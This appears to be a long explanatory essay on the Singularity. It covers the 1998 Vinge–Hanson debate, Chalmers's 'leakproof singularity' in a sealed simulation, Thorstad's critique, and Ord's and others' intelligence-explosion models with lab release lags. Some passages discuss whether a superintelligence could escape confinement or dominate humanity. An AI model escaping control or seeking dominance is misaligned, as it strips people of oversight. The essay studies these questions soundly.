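The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford sent the shortest objection. He wrote that any singularity becomes non-singular once one adds "a simple resistive term", and that in practice there is always such a term. He was thinking of equations like dx/dt = x², in which x reaches infinity in a finite time. Subtracting a small resistive term gives dx/dt = x² − εx³, and x then rises from a small positive value and levels off at 1/ε.

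Benford expected the resistance in the real world to come from breakdowns, power failures and the anger of the people left behind. This is a good argument against infinite growth, and Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite. But it does not rule out very large changes. If ε is one millionth, x still climbs to a million before it stops. Nielsen objected on the list that a superintelligence might get around the resistance, or that the interruptions might be temporary.

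Benford also thought that most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity. A small group might disappear from everyone else's view, but the majority would barely notice, because anyone who wanted physical power would still have to deal with the rest of the world. Vinge disagreed. He thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind.

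Benford and More both expected a superior mind to depend on everyone else to affect the world. But Benford was willing to describe people as "in the Singularity" while the world outside went on much as before, whereas More would not call anything so gradual a Singularity.

Nielsen questioned a different step in the argument. He thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would be a Dominant AI, which he defined as one that takes control of every area where people care about being on top. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, was very intelligent and never ran for president. People and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what one counts, because they mostly do not compete for the same things. A superintelligence might similarly occupy a niche that people hardly use. Nielsen called this Limited AI and suggested that people might harness parts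 of it, as they harnessed the mould that makes penicillin.

Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He added that the best place for a superintelligence might be the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but that "second and third rate superhumans" might unfortunately still be stuck where people live. This is a serious problem for Nielsen's hopeful case, because a single superintelligence that wanted something people needed would be enough to endanger them, even if others had different interests.

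Nielsen's distinction also shows that AI can be deployed without taking control. Penicillin transformed medicine while people remained in control of it. Similarly, a Limited AI could change people's lives enormously while they remained in charge. This would satisfy the deployment definition but would not end the human era.

### Sandberg on the spread of technology

Anders Sandberg, who published a survey of definitions eleven years later, asked who would get the new technology and when. If some groups develop technology faster than it spreads to others, the gap between them grows, and a small group might dominate everyone else. The gap stays limited if the technology spreads quickly enough.

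He thought the evidence was mixed. The number of people who use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off when most people have it. Adoption seemed to be getting faster. Swedes called the mobile phone *yuppie-nalle*, "the yuppie's teddy bear", because in the 1980s hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population did. Trade and scientific publishing also spread knowledge. But people who adopt one useful technology early are more likely to get the next one early too, and many researchers in poor countries could not afford the journals they needed.

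Sandberg doubted that any group could use superintelligence to gain unlimited power. Its owners would need a large enough lead to detect and stop every rival project, and they would have to be willing to use their power even if desperate opponents struck back irrationally. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. Modern development also needs specialists in so many fields that a small group would struggle to get far ahead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

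The argument about specialists is weaker if the technology can do the specialists' work, and Sandberg said he had made few assumptions about the amplification of intelligence. The mobile phone is also an easy case, because a customer can buy one and use it the same day, while a hospital has much more to do to reorganise itself around a new machine.

Vinge replied that differences between countries would matter less over time, and that something like a "third world" might be scattered through every country, perhaps even varying from one city block to the next. He expected new technologies to be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested enormous sums in the old ones. This is the closest he came to arguing that deployment would follow quickly. If he was wrong about how easy installation would be, More's Surge becomes more likely. If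 he was right that conditions could vary from block to block, the Singularity in the deployment sense would have no single date, because it would reach neighbours at different times.

### Vinge's two points

At the head of his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points:

1. If technical progress goes on for another few years, people can plausibly expect to create superhuman intelligence.
2. Once it existed, progress would take forms that are harder to understand, in kind and not just in degree, than the advances of the past.

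Neither point includes a takeoff in days or the end of the human era. When the novelist David Brin wrote of "some form of 'singularity'" that would lift society to a higher and more knowledgeable state, Vinge answered that his own version was "a limited notion" that unfortunately did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". He also called Bostrom's verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

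In 1998 Vinge thought extinction and an extreme acceleration of technology might follow from the Singularity, whereas most people would regard them as the main event. His view is close to the pure growth definition, but he was not entirely consistent, because he told Sandberg that he used the term for one form of progress "and the consequences of that progress".

Leaving speed out of the definition did not mean that Vinge had no opinion about it. He told More that he expected the transition to be extremely fast, but that a slow one "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one". In a message to the list on 16 September, Vinge ranked the possibilities as if he were betting, while remarking that to do so was "really foolish":

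1. A very hard takeoff, arising from finely distributed computer networks.
2. No Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity.
3. A tie between the amplification of human intelligence and "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that people and machines are merging into a global superorganism.

Vinge therefore did not think the outcome he hoped for was the most likely one. Metaman would probably bring a takeoff so gentle that it might be hard to say when it began. At an AI conference in 1982, a member of his audience had told him that this version had happened centuries earlier.

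The same message raises a small problem for the growth definition. Vinge divided the future into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a null case, in which the Singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". But if the Singularity is the creation of a superhuman mind, it can happen without anyone recognising it. Vinge was sorting the cases "for planning purposes", and an event that nobody can detect is much the same as no event when making plans.

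He did suggest watching how engineers built large systems. He would bet on failure if they kept using deterministic methods, but if they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as animals. Today's neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, fit this description fairly well. Such a shift in methods is a sign of growth in machine intelligence, and it could appear in a laboratory long before anyone outside felt an effect.

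### Which disagreements were about the word?

One way to sort the disputes is to imagine giving both sides a complete and accurate history of the next two centuries. They disagree about facts if the history would settle the dispute, and about what "the Singularity" means if it wouldn't.

| Dispute | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a Singularity if one of Bostrom's three claims fails? | Word | The history would show which claims came true, but not which ones the name requires. |
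| Is it a Singularity if a superhuman mind appears and the world changes only gradually? | Word | More would say no. Benford's usage and Vinge's two points suggest yes. |
| Does anything become infinite? | Word | Vinge and Benford agreed that nothing would. |
| Would a superhuman mind transform the world in days or in decades? | Fact | The dates would settle it between More and Vinge. |
| Would growth keep speeding up after a gain in intelligence? | Fact | Records of output would settle it between Hanson and Vinge. |
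| Would superhuman minds depend on other people's infrastructure? | Fact | The history would show who supplied their power and materials. |
| Would a superintelligence be dominant? | Mostly fact | The history would show what it controlled, but readers would have to judge which areas mattered. |
| Would the future be unknowable? | Both | Vinge and Hanson came close to agreement once Vinge had softened the wording. |

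Some commentators proposed changing the name to deal with the verbal disputes. Peter McCluskey thought the mathematical overtones of "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking, and suggested "the transcendence". Vinge rather liked this and agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of his own term, but he noted that the new one might sound religious. The AI theorist Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands, and he thought the future had already become unpredictable for most people. A better name would have prevented some misunderstandings about infinity, but "the transcendence" leaves it just as unclear whether the event is the creation of a mind or its effect on everyone else.

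Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment was the most definite. Nine years before he separated the three schools, he wrote that runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity, and that its final stage might take a fraction of a second. More's question about money and cooperation would then be about the aftermath. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, took the opposite approach. He suggested that if the Singularity is whatever a science-fiction writer cannot imagine, human beings might dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist saw only a modest rise in national output.

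On 11 September Hanson complained that discussions of the Singularity quickly broke up into lists of possibilities, and said he had tried to prevent this by concentrating on Vinge, the person most associated with the word. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. Five days later, after reading Vinge's message about the two points, Hanson gave up. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

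The last charge is a little unfair, because Vinge had given a reason for expecting rapid change, though he did not answer Hanson's objections to that reason. But Hanson was right about the concept. Even if More had accepted both of Vinge's points, he could still have expected a Surge. He and Vinge would then have agreed that a Singularity was coming but still disagreed about whether people would have days or decades afterward to correct their mistakes.

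## Chalmers's thought experiment: superintelligence inside a simulated world

Hanson's debate ended without the specific model that Yudkowsky had asked for. Twelve years later, David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) came closer to providing one. It rebuilt Good's argument from numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The paper also describes superhuman minds that arise inside a simulated world cut off from ours. This would count as a singularity under the growth definition but not under the deployment definition.

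Chalmers noticed that people used "singularity" loosely to mean ever faster technological change with unpredictable results, and strictly to mean a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He adopted a sense in between, which he considered the core one, to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. This defines the singularity as runaway growth in machine intelligence.

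### From AI to AI++

Chalmers used three terms for levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human being.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond human level, say at least as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument goes from each level to the next:

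1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose such generous periods to make the premises easier to accept.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and there is anyone to consider the question only where it did evolve. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012),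 Chalmers accepted that the case for the premise should rest mainly on the argument from the brain.

The second premise relies on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation is not extendible beyond a certain point, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, because programmers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

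The third premise rests on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

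Every step of the argument also carries the condition "absent defeaters". Massimo Pigliucci, who heard an early version as a talk, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that the phrase covered anything that might get in the way and that Chalmers would not define his three terms. The published paper defines the terms and limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or a lack of interest would all be defeaters. If cleverer machines turned out to be no better at designing machines, the third premise would be false, but this would not count as a defeater.

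The condition still protects the argument from the defeaters Chalmers thought most likely, which were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or the machines might decide not to build successors. His conclusion is about what machines could do if nobody stopped them. It requires only that they make more intelligent machines, not that anyone use those machines for anything else.

### Faster or more intelligent

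Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he took from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and computers take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen in that time.

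The machines at the end of this process might be no more intelligent than those at the beginning. Chalmers therefore combined the two explosions, making each generation twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. Ten generations take just under four years and produce machines about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Without the gain in speed, they would take twenty years, so the date of the explosion in his example depends almost entirely on speed. Physical limits would stop both processes from continuing to infinity, though he thought human brains were probably nowhere near those limits.

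In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagined engineers speeding up a simulated world and its inhabitants by the same factor. The inhabitants would feel no change, but if they had a window onto the real universe, they would see it slow down. Outside observers would see the simulation speed up until they could no longer follow it, and eventually it might look to them like random noise. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

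Chalmers thought that insiders would probably notice something, since some processes in their world would not speed up and changes in their algorithms would affect how they thought. But he agreed that speed and intelligence are hard to tell apart. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and guessed that it would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Vinge's speeded-up dog suggests the opposite, because it never reaches a human insight. The two examples are compatible if Chalmers was describing what the being could do to the outside world in a second and Vinge was describing the quality of the dog's thoughts. Only the quality of thought would matter in a simulated world that nobody outside consults.

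### A singularity that nobody outside notices

Chalmers suggested creating AI and AI+ in a virtual environment inside a computer, so that people could check that a new kind of mind was benign before letting it act on them. He called the ideal version, which would let nothing out, a "leakproof singularity". AI+ systems might design better systems through many cycles until there was AI++ "in that world". According to The New Atlantis, he told an audience that superhuman intelligence seemed likely to arise in a simulated world rather than in a robot.

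Suppose such a computer runs for ten years in a locked building, and its inhabitants reach AI++ in the sixth year, but nobody looks. The Singularity happened in the sixth year under the growth definition, but it hasn't happened under the deployment definition, because nobody has put the minds to work and life outside is the same as if the computer had been empty. This is true even if the laboratory counts as part of the world, since the people who built the computer have learned nothing from it.

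The thought experiment shows that the two definitions differ in meaning, not just in emphasis. It only has to be coherent to show this, so it does not matter whether anyone could build the computer. Chalmers's phrase "leakproof singularity" also shows that he meant an explosion of intelligence, since the phrase would be a contradiction if the Singularity were a change in the world outside.

Defenders of the deployment definition have to say whose world they mean, because the simulated world has changed enormously. Its inhabitants may be conscious, and if they are, Chalmers thought that switching them off would be a form of genocide. But the deployment definition concerns human affairs, which a morally important change inside the simulation would not necessarily affect.

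The philosopher Jesse Prinz exposed a similar gap in the growth definition. He used Bostrom's argument that superintelligent beings would run so many simulations that people are probably living in one. If so, the Singularity has probably already happened, somewhere outside the known universe. Nobody who asks when the Singularity will come is asking about that event, so the growth definition should cover only minds created by people or by the machines they build.

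Chalmers did not expect a leakproof singularity to last. He judged it "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system that is useful or even interesting to people must have some effect on them. At a minimum, they have to observe it, which passes information from its world into theirs. Like Vinge, he also thought that people could not reliably confine a superintelligence that tried to escape.

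The argument from observation shows that a simulated world cannot be both completely separate and useful, but it does not show that any contact at all amounts to deployment. If a researcher looks once and learns only that the simulation is still running, the simulated world has affected ours, but not in a way that would invalidate any economic model. The deployment definition begins to apply somewhere between that glance and a cure for every disease, and Chalmers's argument does not locate the point. It does explain why the gap between the growth of machine intelligence and its action on the world might be short, since whoever paid for the computer presumably wanted to find something out.

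### Growing on a fixed computer

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, denied that an intelligence explosion could happen inside a simulated world. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) he argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world through senses and movement, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. If he was right, the growth of intelligence could hardly be separated from its deployment, as with the networks of computers and users that Vinge described.

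Chalmers answered that designers could simulate the surroundings too, and give the minds bodies and a culture. That meets the objection in principle, but the simulation would need much more computing power. He had already conceded that the host computer limits the speed and capacity of everything inside it, and that simulating something like an entire physical world would take enormous processing power. An intelligence explosion in a virtual world might therefore be limited, at least in the near future. He didn't think this was necessarily bad, because it would give people time to study the early systems.

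Hutter went further and considered an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even if the inhabitants kept improving their algorithms. More computers would have to come from factories in the real world. He distinguished an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. An outward explosion would soon compete with people for resources. Chalmers expected even an inward explosion to affect the outside world.

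These points make the ten years in the locked building less likely than they sound. If the computer stays as it is, the minds inside may never reach AI++. If people keep enlarging it, it will use a growing share of the world's chips and electricity, and outsiders will notice. That still wouldn't be deployment, since a machine can use a lot of electricity without doing anything for anyone, but its owners would want some return on the expense.

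### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The thought experiment assumes that the simulated minds reach AI++. Real machines would reach it only if something like the proportionality thesis were true, and Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 replies to his paper concentrated on that thesis. A schoolteacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument by saying that if people could train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching.

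The philosopher David Thorstad later made the thesis his main target. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gave five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
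3. One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole runs only ten times faster.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits, as they have for the shrinking of transistors.
5. Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

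Thorstad also challenged the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing, with only slightly more design ability than an average person, could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, before people had used up the easy ideas. It also concerns design ability, not intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

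Both criticisms of the Turing example are right. The fifth reason is weaker, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Thorstad cites chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in ratings. But the rating scale is roughly logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. Chalmers had warned that an argument for an explosion on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail if that measure is rescaled.

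The best answer to Thorstad doesn't require measuring intelligence. A reader commenting on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argued that progress can speed up even though each improvement is harder than the last, provided that the research done by AI systems grows faster than the difficulty. For example, if each doubling of ability takes twice as much research as the one before, but also quadruples the laboratory's research capacity, each doubling takes half as long as the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes diminishing returns in its equations and still finds an explosion when a similar condition holds.

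This answers the second reason if it is read as a proof that growth must slow down, but Thorstad's paper only asks for evidence that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude. A model that produces an explosion under some conditions is not evidence that real laboratories meet those conditions. Bottlenecks also remain a problem for the model, because extra researchers help little while they all wait for the same experiment or the same chips.

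Part of the dispute is about what "singularity" means. Thorstad's definition includes "a fundamental discontinuity in human history", so he would not count an intelligence explosion confined to a locked building, however far it went. Another reader of the summary asked why growth had to be sustained, when a few days of it might be enough to make machines more intelligent than people. The reply was that a short burst would resemble the growth of the human population since 1800, which was impressive but nothing like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The reader answered that the discontinuity comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate. In the simulated world, humans are no longer the most intelligent agents, but they still control their own fate.

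Thorstad concluded that people should worry less about one system improving itself within days or months and taking over the world. Slower growth would give rival projects time to compete and people time to react. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosopher's assessment of such criticisms, agrees that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do in ways that matter for safety. A laboratory would have to prepare for such a change even if its machines never came near AI++.

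## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Thorstad and his critics disagree about whether machine intelligence could keep growing faster and faster, and no existing machine can settle the question. In August 2026 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, worked out the mathematical requirements for such growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He found that a true vertical asymptote is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. Whether growth has such an asymptote depends mainly on how quickly each AI system can produce its successor, and hardly at all on how large each improvement is. The time between successive systems also determines how far publicly available AI lags behind the AI in laboratories, and therefore how much it matters whether "the Singularity" means growth or deployment.

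### The growth equation

Let A be a measure of an AI system's capability. The usual model makes the rate at which A grows depend on A itself:

dA/dt = kAʳ

The constant k sets the overall speed, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of growth. The next doubling requires twice the increase at twice the rate, so it takes as long as the last one, and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction, 2/2ʳ, of the time the previous one took. As with Hanson's self-improving engineer, these times add up to a finite total, so A has a vertical asymptote.

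If A starts at 1, the asymptote comes at time 1/(k(r − 1)). Suppose k is 0.5 a year. With r at 1.5, the time is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or 4 years. The first doubling takes about 14 months, and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, the asymptote comes after 10 years. With r at exactly 1, there is no asymptote, and A keeps doubling about every 17 months.

| r | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 3 years | Asymptote |
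|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | None |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 5.95 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 4 years |

After a year, the highest of the three values is less than 8 per cent above the lowest, and Ord considers existing measurements of AI capability rough and noisy. Someone with a year of data could therefore easily mistake a world three years from an asymptote for a world that will never reach one.

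The power law is also just a convenient choice. Ord replaced kAʳ with any function f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity.

There is an asymptote if this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive at every level of A. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. It depends on f(A) at all levels, including those no system has reached, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an asymptote without assuming a particular shape for f(A).

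Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote, although this cannot happen under the power law. Ord's example is f(A) = A log A. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so A remains finite at every finite time. It still eventually exceeds any exponential. With k at 0.5 a year and a starting value of 2, A would have 45 digits after ten years, compared with a value of about 297 under ordinary exponential growth.

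An equation like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Ord thinks it is a rather special case as long as growth is continuous. The equation shows that an asymptote is a bad test of whether a runaway has happened, since anyone would call growth to a 45-digit number in a decade a runaway, even without an asymptote.

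### More workers or more intelligent ones?

Many recent models get their equation from the economics of research. In these models, progress depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how hard new ideas have become to find:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour, L, is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. If A is that efficiency and computing power stays fixed, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes the earlier one with r = 1 + λ − β. It has an asymptote when λ is greater than β.

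Ord points out that when A doubles in this model, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but each is no more intelligent than before, so this is not a model of growing intelligence. He calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also spend some time making their successors more intelligent.

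A labour explosion is certainly a runaway process, but it fits the growth definition awkwardly. A billion copies of a competent researcher amount to a superhuman intelligence only if the whole group counts as a single intellect. A labour explosion fits the deployment definition better, because a billion competent workers could transform the economy even if none of them was a genius.

The choice of measure can also produce an asymptote that means very little. If engineers measure an AI system by the average time between its mistakes, the figure becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its success rate has only reached 100 per cent. Ord warns that the "time horizon" published by the research organisation METR behaves somewhat like this. This widely used measure is based on how long people need for the tasks that an AI system can do, and it could become infinite for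 a system that was still worse than people at learning or creative work.

### Generation time

AI systems improve in steps, whereas the equations assume continuous improvement. People or machines have to design each system, train it and put it to work before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If every generation takes six months, only a finite number of generations occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on every date and has no asymptote. A can still become huge. If each generation adds the square of the current value, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and then more than ten trillion within three years. In the continuous equation, by contrast, growth in proportion to A² would have an asymptote.

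Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so infinitely many generations fit into a year. This is how the speed explosion that Chalmers described works. The size of each improvement then hardly matters, because even if every generation added only 1, A would pass every finite level before the 12 months were over.

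However, there is an asymptote only if the generations shorten quickly enough. If they take 6 months, then 6/2, 6/3, 6/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. If the first takes 6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total is 60 months, which is when the asymptote occurs. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time.

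Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. An AI system might take only seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds it, but that software accounts for a small part of its capability, and the gains would soon run out. Better training methods take months to improve a system, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to develop. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the generations, settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

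This would not make the process safe. Even if AI only sped up research tenfold, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

### What a fixed delay before release does

Ord does not model release, but adding it takes only one division. Suppose a laboratory uses each new model for research as soon as it is finished, and releases it after three months of tests. The average number of generations by which the public lags behind the laboratory is then the delay divided by the generation time.

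| Generation time | Average lag in generations | Laboratory's lead if each generation doubles capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | None half the time, twofold the other half |
| 3 months | 1 | Twofold |
| 1 month | 3 | Eightfold |
| 1 week | 13 | About 8,000-fold |

The same thing happens in the continuous equation. With r at 1.5 and the asymptote at 4 years, a three-month delay puts the laboratory's AI 14 per cent ahead of the public's after three months and 56 per cent ahead after three years. Three months before the asymptote, the laboratory's AI is four times as capable as the public's.

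In the extreme case, each generation takes half as long as the one before. The laboratory finishes its models at months 6, 9, 10.5 and so on, and has finished infinitely many by month 12. At month 12 it is just releasing the second model, which it finished at month 9. It releases the rest over the next three months.

In this example, the Singularity in the growth sense and full release are still only three months apart, but the gap between what the laboratory has and what everyone else has at any given moment grows. While a generation takes six months, anyone who follows released products has a fair idea of what exists. Once a generation takes a month, the laboratory has already replaced a model three times by the time it passes its pre-release tests. If one of the replacements is dangerous to use inside the laboratory, these tests will reveal the danger too late.

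This assumes that the delay stays fixed. If AI systems take over the testing and the delay shrinks along with the generation time, the lag remains at half a generation. But people still have to read the results and decide what to do about them, and those parts of the delay will not shrink sixfold just because models arrive six times faster. A laboratory could also lengthen the lag by skipping releases.

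### Delays inside the laboratory

The growth of AI slows if a laboratory's researchers have to wait before they can use a new AI system. This wait keeps capability finite in the mathematical model by Li and colleagues. A wait before release does not slow growth directly, because the researchers already have the system.

Growth in their model is still fast. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had improved tenfold would have improved a hundredfold after one doubling period, ten-thousandfold after two and a hundred-million-fold after three.

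Making laboratories wait before using new models internally would therefore slow the growth of intelligence. A rule that applied only to release would have little effect on that growth and would let the public fall further behind. The internal rule would have to cover all of a laboratory's models, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted one class of models to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to that class for one kind of training fell by 59 per cent, but extra work on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction.

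### How much warning would there be?

The main model in Li and colleagues' paper leaves out the delay and adds chance. Improvements arrive at random moments, more often as capability rises. In this model, chance affects only when an explosion happens, not whether it does. The paper's example starts with capability doubling in about four and a half months and uses a growth equation with an exponent of 1.39. Without chance, capability would become infinite after 16.65 months.

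Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell this kind of growth from steady exponential growth. They assumed ideal conditions for the observer, who sees each improvement as it happens and knows both the original pace and exactly how quickly an explosion would speed it up. The observer only has to choose between the two hypotheses, with at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong whichever is true. All times in the table are in months.

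| Size of each improvement | Average time to the asymptote | 90 per cent range | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer has most of a year to act if progress consists of many small steps, but almost no warning if it consists of a few large leaps. Somebody outside the laboratory who learned of each improvement three months late would have less warning in either case. When each improvement is a doubling, that person would on average get the evidence after the asymptote.

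A response that takes twelve months to prepare would have to begin even earlier. If improvements come as doublings, people would need to start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, so they would already be too late.

Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are not forecasts. Nobody knows how large a typical improvement is, or even what should count as one. The strength of the feedback is also very uncertain. In their notation, an explosion requires a ratio above 1, and one estimate they cite has a 90 per cent range from about 0.73 to 2.09, so there might be no explosion.

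### Software, chips and factories

The length of a generation depends on what AI has to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three cases. In a software explosion, AI improves its own algorithms, data and training methods using existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also researches and designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also make more chips, which includes mining the raw materials and building the factories.

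| Type of explosion | Slowest step | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | About 50 per cent | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Producing a stock of new chips, many months | About 75 per cent | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | Building new factories, years | About 90 per cent | 10²³-fold with energy captured on Earth |

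"Effective computing power" counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Davidson and his co-authors call their figures very rough, and the chances leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The chances rise down the table because each type includes the feedback loops of the ones above it. Robots also make the last loop easier to sustain, since doubling their number doubles how many new ones they can build, at least until materials run short.

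A software explosion could take place entirely inside one company's data centres, so it allows the widest gap between growth and deployment. Davidson and colleagues warn that it could concentrate power in a single country or even a single company. An AI-technology explosion would also need the chip industries of countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Their factories would have to use what the AI had designed, so the growth itself would involve some action on the world.

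A full-stack explosion requires large-scale action in the world. Robots would be digging mines and running factories before machine intelligence reached its later, higher levels, and even someone who does not count a laboratory as part of "the world" would have to count mines and factories. This partly reverses the usual order of events, because people put capable machines to work first and that work leads to far more intelligent ones. A laboratory could not keep this secret, and it would make little sense to wait for a final release decision when the machines had already been working outside for years.

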